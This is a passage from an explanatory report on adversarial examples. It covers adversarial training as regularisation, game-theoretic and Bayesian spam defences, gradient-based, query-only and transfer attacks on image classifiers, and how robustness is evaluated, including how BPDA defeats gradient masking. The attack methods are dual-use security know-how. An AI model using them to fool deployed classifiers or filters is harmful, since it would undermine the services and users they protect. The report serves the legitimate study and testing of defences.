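In the example, the three terms are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.09. The middle term looks like the lasso penalty, except that its strength depends on the size of the residual. Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, predicting disease progression from ten measurements such as age, blood pressure and body mass index. As they raised the ℓ∞ budget, coefficients dropped to exactly zero, much as in the lasso. Training against an ℓ2 adversary resembled ridge regression at first, but all the coefficients dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3, whereas the ridge coefficients decayed slowly.

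A data set with one observation, x = 1 and y = 1, and a model with one coefficient, β, are enough to show this abruptness. The worst-case loss is (|1 − β| + ε|β|)². If ε is below 1, the best choice is β = 1, because raising β towards 1 reduces the residual |1 − β| by more than it increases the opponent's contribution ε|β|. If ε is above 1, the best choice is β = 0, because the opponent can push x past zero, which makes x useless for predicting y.

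| Strength (ε or λ) | Worst-case fitting | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Down the columns, worst-case fitting jumps from a perfect fit to no fit, while the other two methods change gradually, although a strength of 0.5 means something different in each column. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the perfect fit in the upper row holds more generally. If a model has at least as many features as observations, and no observation is a weighted combination of the others, then below some positive budget the worst-case solution passes exactly through every training point. Of all the solutions that do so, it has the smallest ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ opponent and the smallest ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 opponent. The lasso and ridge regression reach these respective solutions only in the limit, as λ shrinks to zero. In this setting, a small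 adversarial budget therefore gives no protection against noisy training labels, because the model reproduces the noise too.

The closest relative of worst-case fitting is the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso that penalises the length of the whole list of residuals instead of its square. The training data can be laid out as a table with one row per example and one column per feature. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training corresponds to an opponent with a separate budget for each row, and the square-root lasso to an opponent with a separate budget for each column. The main attraction of the square-root lasso is that the analyst can set the penalty without knowing how noisy the data are. According to *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), worst-case fitting shares this advantage. For example, if y is measured in grams instead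 of kilograms, the residuals and coefficients all grow by a factor of 1,000. Every term of the worst-case loss grows by the same factor, so the best ε stays the same, whereas the lasso's λ has to change.

For classification, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the worst case of logistic regression. Write the label y as +1 or −1, the score as w·x + b, and the margin as m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An ℓ∞ opponent lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

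ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

The paper's formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which is correct only for y = +1. The ℓ1 norm is inside the loss here, whereas the lasso adds it outside, so the adversarial penalty depends on each example's margin. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 1. For an example with a margin of 0.5, the opponent raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.97. For one with a margin of 6, the loss rises only from 0.002 to 0.007. A lasso penalty would add the same amount in both cases. The adversarial penalty nearly vanishes once a model classifies its training examples correctly by a wide margin. If the model fits badly, with many negative margins, the penalty applies almost in full and makes the fit worse.

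Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that a plain ℓ1 penalty overestimates the damage an opponent can do, especially in networks with many classes and layers, because a single perturbation cannot do maximal damage to every unit at once. They successfully trained networks on handwritten digits against an FGSM opponent with ε = 0.25. When they instead put an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was so strong that training error stayed above 5%. Adversarial training therefore closely resembles regularisation in linear models, but the resemblance is a poor guide to deep networks.

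### An opponent who shifts the whole distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation gives the opponent a different kind of freedom. Instead of altering each input within its own budget, the opponent replaces the distribution P of the data with another distribution Q that is not too far away:

min over θ of max over Q within distance ρ of P of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)]

What the opponent can do depends on how the modeller measures distance between distributions. One option is to measure the furthest that any single input has to move to turn P into Q. If labels are fixed, an opponent limited to a distance of ρ can then move every input by up to ρ, so the problem is the same as minimising the adversarial risk with a budget of ρ.

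Another option is to limit the average distance that inputs move, which lets the opponent move some inputs less and others further. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly and each needs a change of size 0.3 before the model gets it wrong. With a limit of 0.1 on each image, the opponent cannot cause any errors. With an average limit of 0.1, the changes can total 1.0, which is enough to make the model misclassify three of the ten. A model can therefore appear 100% robust under one limit and 70% robust under the other.

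Some measures of distance compare only how probable each input is under P and Q. An opponent limited by such a measure can make rare inputs common but cannot create an input that P would never produce. This limit suits a developer who worries that night-time photographs will be more common in use than in training. It does not suit adversarial examples, which hardly ever occur naturally.

The adversarial risk can also bound the error caused by shifts that nobody intends. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, define it as the probability that a region around a new data point contains at least one misprediction. If conditions in use differ from those in training only by moving points within their regions, the ordinary error rate in use cannot exceed this probability. Campi and colleagues consider cases such as a device that engineers design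 with simulated data and then use in the real world. Their method trains a regression model on a few altered copies of each example, then uses the same training data to bound the risk over the entire region, including alterations not used in training.

### Opponents with costs and aims of their own

All the opponents so far try to make the learner's loss as high as possible and give up nothing to make their changes. In their 2004 work on spam, Dalvi and colleagues instead gave both sides utilities. Their spammer gains 20 units when a spam message gets through and gives up 1 unit for each word added, so the spammer will add up to 20 words. The spammer looks for the changes that get the message past the filter while giving up the least utility, and leaves the message alone if they would take more than the spammer stands to gain. Legitimate senders do not change their messages.

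The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of each word in spam and in legitimate mail, and multiplies these probabilities as if words occurred independently. To account for the spammer, Dalvi and colleagues change only the probability of seeing a given message if it is spam. They calculate it by adding up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into the observed one. A message full of innocent words then looks suspicious if a spammer would have produced exactly that message.

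They tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, counting a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93 and raised no false alarms. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the one that anticipated the attack missed 164.

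These impressive figures come from a test that favoured the defence. The spammer was unaware of the new filter and attacked the old one, using exactly the strategy that the new filter was designed to counter. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides continue to take turns, they never settled on fixed strategies. Spammers added certain innocent words, the filter stopped treating those words as innocent, spammers dropped them, and the filter began treating them as innocent again.

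Game theorists would prefer to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues judged this computation intractable in general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) made it tractable with a simpler model. The attacker receives a reward that depends on the type of attack and keeps it even if caught, but incurs a fixed penalty for being detected. The defender loses what the attacker gains and incurs a further penalty for false alarms.

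In most cases no fixed classifier is an equilibrium strategy in this game. Suppose a large fraud brings the attacker 3 units, a small one brings 1, and detection costs them 4. If the defender always flags large transactions, the attacker makes small ones, and if the defender never flags large ones, the attacker makes those. If the defender flags large transactions half the time and small ones never, both kinds of fraud bring the attacker 1 unit on average, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by choosing at random among rules of the form "flag anything worth more than t to an attacker". The attacker imitates normal users, but only within the most rewarding types of attack.

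Dritsoula and colleagues criticise worst-case methods as too pessimistic because they assume that the attacker's aims are exactly opposed to the defender's. Yet their own analysis relies on their game being strategically equivalent to one with exactly opposed payoffs. The two games differ because false alarms matter to the defender but not to the attacker. They argue more convincingly that a defence has to weigh false alarms against the attacks it stops, which an adversarial risk with the same loss for every error does not do.

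### A probability distribution over the attacker

To solve any of these games, the defender has to know the attacker's rewards and costs. Game theorists call such information common knowledge when both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that the assumption of common knowledge was unlikely to hold in practice, but thought each side could make a rough guess. Ríos Insua and colleagues regard the assumption as untenable in security, where opponents try to hide such information. They add that the standard remedy for private information, the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, still requires both sides to share prior beliefs about what is hidden.

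Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, advises only the defender and treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) applied it to spam in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*. When a message x′ arrives, and all errors are equally bad, the filter compares two quantities:

P(spam) · [sum over possible originals x of P(x | spam) · P(attacker turns x into x′)]

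P(legitimate) · P(x′ | legitimate)

It outputs "spam" if the first is larger. Under common knowledge, the probability that the attacker turns x into x′ would be either 0 or 1, and the rule would reduce to that of Dalvi and colleagues. Without common knowledge, the defender estimates this probability by simulation. The defender specifies distributions for the attacker's rewards, costs and beliefs about the filter, draws values from them, and works out what an attacker with those values would do. The defender repeats this many times and uses the share of simulated attackers who turn x into x′ as the estimate.

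The attacker's beliefs about the filter are the hardest part to model, because they include beliefs about what the defender expects the attacker to do. This reasoning can continue forever, so Naveiro and colleagues recommend stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and using a vague distribution there. Computation is another obstacle. If a filter looks for n words, there are 2ⁿ ways to alter a message, so Naveiro and colleagues concentrated on spammers who add at most one word. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) later extended the approach to more than two classes and most types of classifier, including neural networks. The method simulates original inputs and attacks on them, keeps the originals whose attacked versions resemble what the defender has observed, and averages the classifier's outputs over those originals.

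The results on spam are encouraging. Ríos Insua and colleagues report that adding one well-chosen word to each spam message in a collection of 4,601 messages cut the accuracy of an ordinary naive Bayes filter from 89% to 76%. The Bayesian method reached 92% on the altered messages. Naveiro and colleagues also compared it with the game-theoretic solution. When the simulated attacker held the beliefs that the game assumed, the two did about equally well if the Bayesian defender was fairly confident about the attacker, but the Bayesian method did worse if the defender was too uncertain. When the attacker's beliefs differed from those assumed, the Bayesian method did better. The method's inventors simulated all of these attackers.

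### Where the recommendations differ

The objection about common knowledge applies more strongly to the games than to the min-max formula. A defender who minimises the adversarial risk does not need to know what the attacker wants or believes, because the maximum over Δ covers every attacker who stays within Δ. The drawback is that the defender prepares for attacks that may never come.

In a small example of this conflict, 50 of 100 messages are spam, each with a suspicion score of 3. Of the 50 legitimate messages, 40 score 1 and 10 score 2. Spammers can, with some effort, lower a message's score by one point. A lenient filter blocks only messages that score 3, and a strict filter blocks those that score 2 or more. The table gives the number of errors, counting missed spam and false alarms equally.

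| | No spam altered | One in ten altered | All altered by 1 point | All altered by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict filter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

The worst-case defender assumes that all spam drops by one point and chooses the strict filter, which then makes 10 errors instead of 50. A Bayesian defender estimates how many spammers would alter their messages. Suppose that delivering a message is worth 1 unit, and that the defender considers any cost of altering it between 0 and 10 units equally likely. Against the lenient filter, altering a message is then worthwhile for one spammer in ten, so the Bayesian expects 5 errors and chooses the lenient filter. A game theorist who treated the average cost of 5 as common knowledge would also choose the lenient filter, but would expect no errors.

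The Bayesian choice depends on an estimate that the defender can hardly check. If the costs range from 0 to 4 units instead, a quarter of spammers alter their messages and the lenient filter makes 12.5 errors on average, so the strict one is better. The game theorist, using the average cost of 2, would still choose the lenient filter. If someone publishes a free tool that alters messages automatically, the cost drops to nearly zero and the lenient filter lets all the spam through.

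The worst-case choice also depends on a guess about what spammers can do, rather than what they will do. If they find a way to lower the score by two points, the strict filter misses all the spam and still blocks 10 legitimate messages, so it does worse than the lenient one. The bound holds however spammers behave within the perturbation set, but it does not cover changes outside it.

Whether it is safer to assume a distribution over attackers or a worst case over a stated set of changes depends on what the defender can observe. A mail provider sees how spammers respond to each new filter, can estimate how many will adapt, and does harm by blocking legitimate messages, so it can put its knowledge to good use in a distribution over attackers. The developer of an image classifier usually has no record of past attackers to learn from, and a single successful method can spread to all attackers.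 A worst-case bound is therefore easier for the developer to justify, as long as the stated set includes the changes an attacker would actually make.

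## How are adversarial examples found?

FGSM takes one step and stops. An attacker with more computing time can treat the attack as an optimisation problem and search for a better perturbation. A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

A fixed-budget attack tackles the inner task of the min-max formula:

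maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Solving the minimum-distortion problem gives the distance from an image to its nearest error, and solving the fixed-budget problem shows whether any error lies within a given distance ε. Knowing the exact distance would solve both problems. For example, if the nearest errors for three images lie at distances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, robust accuracy is two thirds at ε = 0.04 and one third at ε = 0.06. But attacks on large networks only approximate these distances, so a failed attack does not prove that no error lies within ε.

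### Looking for the smallest change

The condition f(x + δ) ≠ y is awkward for an optimiser, because the predicted class stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty. For a target class l, they minimised

c‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, l)

The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second is the loss measured against the attacker's label l, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in l. A larger weight c requires a greater gain in confidence for the same increase in length. If c is too large, the image hardly changes and the attack fails, and if c is too small, the perturbation is longer than necessary. The search therefore has to run for several values of c and keep the largest one that still produces the target class. The paper specifies the smallest, which appears to be a slip. For each c, Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS,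 a standard algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it is an approximation.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this structure but changed the error term. They minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_other − Z_target, −κ)

Z_target is the network's raw score for the target class, before the last step converts scores into probabilities, and Z_other is the highest raw score of any other class. With κ = 0, the error term is positive until the target class has the highest score, and then it is zero. Only the distance matters after that, so the search moves the image back towards the original until the target class barely leads. With a positive κ, the target class must lead by at least κ, which makes the network more confident in its error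 but requires a larger change to the image. The constant c multiplies the error term, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works, which Carlini and Wagner found with a form of binary search. To keep every pixel within range, they wrote each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searched over w instead.

On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes, the attack succeeded on every image when it compared raw scores, but on only 44% when it compared probabilities. Near the original image, the network gives the target class almost no probability, so the slope is nearly zero and only a huge c moves the search. The slope is far steeper close to the boundary, where the same c makes the search overshoot.

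The ℓ∞ norm needs different treatment because it measures only the largest change to any pixel. Gradient descent therefore shrinks one pixel's change while another grows, and swings back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time the search succeeded. On ImageNet, their attack needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.004 to cause an untargeted error, about one brightness step in an 8-bit file.

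*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) does not use the weight c. For a linear classifier with weights w and score s, the shortest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary is −(s/‖w‖₂²)·w, which has length |s|/‖w‖₂. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the boundary of that linear approximation, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the class changes. If there are several classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves toward the nearest.

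On one MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, compared with over four seconds for the L-BFGS search, and its perturbations were about a fifth shorter. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which is designed for the ℓ∞ norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also applied one ε to the whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, so most images were changed more than was needed to fool it.

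DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest adversarial perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner's attack often found smaller ones. Its average ℓ2 distortion was 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, and 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. But *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10 and on three ImageNet networks, with Carlini and Wagner's attack run at its default settings. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image is therefore a better way to estimate the distance to the nearest error than relying on one attack.

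### Looking for the highest loss within a budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. Despite its name it climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative loss. For an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
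4. Return any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value, or left its legal range, to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of L at xₜ))

PGD's objective has no distance term because the projection enforces the limit on perturbation size. PGD therefore makes the perturbation as large as the limit allows if that raises the loss, and pushes the image well past the decision boundary at which a minimum-distortion attack would stop.

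A small example shows why several steps can succeed where one fails. Suppose an attacker can change two features by a and b, each at most 0.1 in either direction, and the classifier's margin is

m(a, b) = 0.12 − a + 0.1b − 15ab

The model makes an error when the margin is negative, and the loss rises as the margin falls. At the original input, the margin is 0.12, with slopes of −1 in a and 0.1 in b, so FGSM raises a and lowers b by the full budget. This moves the input to (0.1, −0.1), where the margin is higher, at 0.16. The linear terms lower the margin by 0.11, but the product term, which has zero slope at the origin, adds 0.15.

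PGD with a step of 0.05 begins in the same direction and then corrects itself:

| Point (a, b) | Margin | Slope in a | Slope in b | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.12 | −1 | 0.1 | Raise a, lower b |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 0.1025 | −0.25 | −0.65 | Raise both |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.02 | −1 | −1.4 | Raise both, then return a to 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0.05) | −0.05 | | | Error found |

After the first step, the slope in b has changed sign, so PGD now moves b in the opposite direction. One more step would reach (0.1, 0.1), where the margin is −0.12, the lowest in the set.

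On the same function, DeepFool jumps first to (0.119, −0.012) and then to (0.124, −0.002), just past the boundary. That perturbation has length 0.124, but the nearest error, at about (0.074, 0.045), is 0.087 away. PGD's perturbation, (0.1, 0.05), is also shorter, at 0.112, even though PGD does not minimize length. DeepFool missed the nearest error because its first jump followed a slope that pointed in a different direction, and it stopped at the first error it found.

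### Does PGD find the worst point?

PGD can also get stuck. If it starts at (−0.05, −0.08) in the example, the slopes lead it to (−0.1, −0.1), where the margin is 0.06. Every permitted step from there raises the margin, so the attack ends without finding a misclassification, even though one exists in the opposite corner. The usual remedy is to restart from other random points and keep the best result.

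A real network could have many such traps. To see how much they matter, Mądry and colleagues took five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each one, continuing until the loss levelled off. For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set. The loss was lower midway between two end points than at either of them, so they were separate peaks of almost equal height.

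This is good evidence that PGD's result does not depend much on where it starts. If even one start in 10,000 led to a much higher peak, the chance of missing it in 100,000 attempts would be about 1 in 22,000. But if only one start in ten million led to it, there would be a 99% chance that all 100,000 runs missed it. Such narrow regions are easy to imagine in high dimensions. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, a region half as wide as the perturbation set in every direction fills only 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of its volume. All the runs also relied on the same gradients, so they could all fail for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher peaks may exist, and conjecture only that attacks using gradients will not find significantly higher ones.

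Small differences in loss can still decide whether an image counts as an error. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained to resist PGD, with ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.2% against a single run of 40 steps, 91.8% against 100 steps, 90.4% against 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. The longest search therefore found errors that the shortest had missed on almost 4% of all images.

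### Searching with queries alone

All these attacks need gradients, which the attacker can calculate only with the model's parameters. An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores can estimate a gradient instead. The most direct way is to raise and lower each pixel value slightly and see how the score changes. An input to Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet network, contains 268,203 numbers, so one gradient would take over half a million queries.

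Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their attack draws a random pattern u, queries the model at x + σu and x − σu for a small σ, and multiplies u by the difference between the two scores for the target class. This difference is large for patterns that point along the gradient and near zero for patterns perpendicular to it. The average of many weighted patterns, divided by 2σ, approximates the gradient, and the attack passes the signs of this estimate to PGD.

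They tested this on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05 and random target classes. With access to the scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only its top class and that class's score, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries.

If the model returns only a label, a small change to the image usually doesn't change the output, so the attacker has no difference to measure. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to the image many times and used the share of noisy copies given the target label as a substitute score. The attack worked on 90% of images but took a median of 2.7 million queries.

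The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues uses only the model's predicted labels, not its scores. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as pure noise, and gradually makes it resemble the original. At each step it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original unchanged, then a small move towards the original, and it undoes any move that restores the correct label. The image moves along the decision boundary as the perturbation shrinks. When sideways moves are so small that the boundary is nearly flat over their length, about half of them should keep the image misclassified, so the attack shortens the moves if fewer than half do and lengthens them if more do.

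The Boundary Attack performs well for a method with so little information about the model. On three ImageNet networks, its perturbations were smaller than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings and somewhat larger than DeepFool's. Its main drawback is the large number of queries it needs, many of which test moves that it then rejects.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the moves that the Boundary Attack rejects. From a point on the boundary, it tries many small random steps, adds up those that land on the wrong-label side and subtracts the others. The total points roughly across the boundary, so the attack uses it in place of a gradient. It moves in that direction, then does a binary search between the new point and the original image to find a boundary point closer to the original. It needs significantly fewer queries than the Boundary Attack.

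The number of queries matters because services limit how many they accept. Chen and colleagues note that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 11,550 queries take about six minutes, but 2.7 million take 25 hours for one image. They add that a service could detect and block long runs of nearly identical images.

### Attacking a substitute model

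An attacker can build adversarial examples on a substitute model, such as a public network, without querying the target. This works if the examples transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Brendel and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker generates artificial inputs, uses the target to label them and trains the substitute on those labels. They note that this had worked on simple data such as MNIST, but that nobody had yet shown it to work on complex photographs.

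Szegedy and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples transfer between six MNIST models. Three were linear classifiers with weak, medium and strong penalties on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. One was a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified. Each row uses one set of altered images, and size is the root-mean-square change per pixel.

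| Images made to fool | Linear, weak | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | Network, 100 | Network, 200 | Auto-encoder | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| Network, 100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
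| Network, 200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| No model (random noise) | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| No model (unaltered) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Transfer rates range from 2% to 87.1%, but the raw figures can mislead. The strongly penalised linear model misclassifies 21.2% of the unaltered images, so its 21.1% error rate on images made for the 100-unit network is not evidence of transfer. The highest rates come from images made for the two most heavily penalised linear models, which also required the largest changes. The networks provide the clearest evidence of transfer, because they make no errors on unaltered or noisy images but misclassify between 2% and 48% of images made for other models.

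Minimum-distortion examples transfer poorly because they lie just past one model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may be slightly further out. Szegedy and colleagues showed this with two networks of the same design trained on separate halves of the MNIST training data. Test images altered to fool one network raised the other's error to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they lengthened the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rose to 43%.

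Plain PGD uses its whole budget but still transfers badly between modern image models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 500 images that every model had classified correctly and altered them to attack ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over a picture. They then tried the altered images on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, and on ViT-B and Swin-B, transformers that process a picture as a set of patches. The table shows success rates in percent for PGD and for OPS, the strongest transfer attack they tested.

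| Attack on ResNet-50 | Budget | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, any wrong class | 16/255 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| PGD, any wrong class | 4/255 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| OPS, any wrong class | 16/255 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| OPS, any wrong class | 4/255 | 21.8 | 8.2 | 13.0 |
| OPS, chosen class | 16/255 | 20.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 |

All five attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself on at least 96% of the images. PGD evidently exploits details specific to the model it attacks. OPS counters this by computing gradients under many random transformations and perturbations, so the final change does not depend on any one version of the image.

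Most studies of transfer use the larger budget, 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this overstates the danger, because a change that large may damage the picture enough to confuse any model. PGD had the same budget but rarely fooled the other models, which counts against the simplest version of this argument. However, OPS may damage the picture more than PGD does, and it succeeds much less often when it must produce a chosen class, suggesting that many of its errors are indiscriminate. Whatever the cause, a success rate of 65–83% at 16/255 is a poor predictor of success within 4/255.

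Success rates also vary widely between studies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared over a hundred transfer attacks, most of them on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. In their tests, OPS fooled a ViT model on 90.6% of images, compared with 65.0% in the table above. They also found that an attack can be weaker on the model it was built on but transfer better. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images, while ten smaller steps of the same kind fooled it on 99.6%. When transferred to VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the single step succeeded on 54.6% and the ten steps on 36.5%.

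Adversarial examples seem to transfer better between models of similar design. *NAT* (2025) describes an attack developed on VGG-16 that fooled 16 convolutional networks on 84.0% of images on average, but seven transformers on only 25.0%. With 40 attempts per image instead of one, the figure for transformers rose to 53.5%, so an attacker who can try repeatedly depends less on a good substitute model. Among medical-image models, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1–93.4% between transformers and 72–82.4% between convolutional networks.

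Images that fool one model may not fool another with the same design. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also ran PGD on a copy of ResNet-50 that its developers had trained to resist attack, with a budget of 4/255. The resulting images fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, whereas PGD run directly on the ordinary model fooled it every time.

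## How is a model tested against worst-case inputs?

To measure robust accuracy, testers attack every test image within the budget and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an error exists, since anyone can run the altered image through the model and see the wrong answer. If an attack fails, a better one might still find an error in the same perturbation set. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is therefore enough to refute a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can work.

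Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Suppose a model classifies every image in a ten-image test set correctly except image 10. Testers then attack the model in several ways, always with the same budget.

| Attack | Images it turns into errors | Images still right | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9 | 90% |
| FGSM | 1, 2 | 7 | 70% |
| PGD | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 50% |
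| Query attack | 2, 5 | 7 | 70% |
| Best attack for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 40% |

The model is the same in every row, and the score falls only because the attacker improves. Athalye and colleagues recommend the method in the last row, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Even 40% may be too high. If all three attacks missed an error within the budget for image 6, the true figure is 30%.

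Athalye and colleagues also object to threat models that artificially limit the attacker's computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, but succeeds equally often on both, the first model is no more robust than the second.

### Accuracy at different budgets

Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the attacker's budget. The resulting security evaluation curve starts at the clean accuracy, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. They illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers. The one with the higher clean accuracy loses accuracy faster, so the curves cross, and the other is the better choice for a developer who expects attacks with budgets beyond the crossing.

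The same reversal occurs in practice. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained three versions of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two also trained on PGD examples, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. The table gives each version's accuracy in percent. Where the attack budget is above zero, the attack is 20-step PGD with three random starts.

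| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD with ε = 0.1 | 86.0 | 73.0 | 8.4 |
| PGD with ε = 0.2 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 68.2 |

The ranking at ε = 0.1 is the exact reverse of the ranking without an attack. The two PGD-trained models differ by about 2 percentage points at ε = 0.1 but by 60 at ε = 0.2, so a tester who stopped at ε = 0.1 would have missed the main difference between them.

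A defence may also help over only part of the curve. Biggio and Roli describe a test on a humanoid robot's vision system, which they had modified to reject any image whose internal features lay far from those of the training images. The rule helped against small perturbations, although it caused some extra mistakes on unaltered images. It stopped working with larger perturbations because the features of an altered image looked just like those of the class the attacker had chosen.

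A correct curve of robust accuracy against the attacker's budget eventually falls to the level of guessing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model has to give them all the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If the measured curve stays well above that, the attack is missing inputs that fool the model.

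### Gradient masking

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss to choose how to change the input. A defence can make that gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples, and researchers call this gradient masking. For example, the two-pixel classifier from the start of the report has score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and input (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the developer rounds each pixel to one decimal place before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel then does not change the score, so the gradient is exactly zero and FGSM cannot alter the image.

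The classifier has nevertheless become easier to fool. The image (0.44, 0.56) rounds to (0.4, 0.6), which has a score of 0, so the answer changes from A to B. That takes a change of only 0.06 per pixel, whereas the original classifier required 0.1. To find the error, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's answer but ignore it when computing the slopes. The gradient is then (−1.13, 0.76), as before, and FGSM works again. Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It can replace any step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth substitute, but only when computing the slopes.

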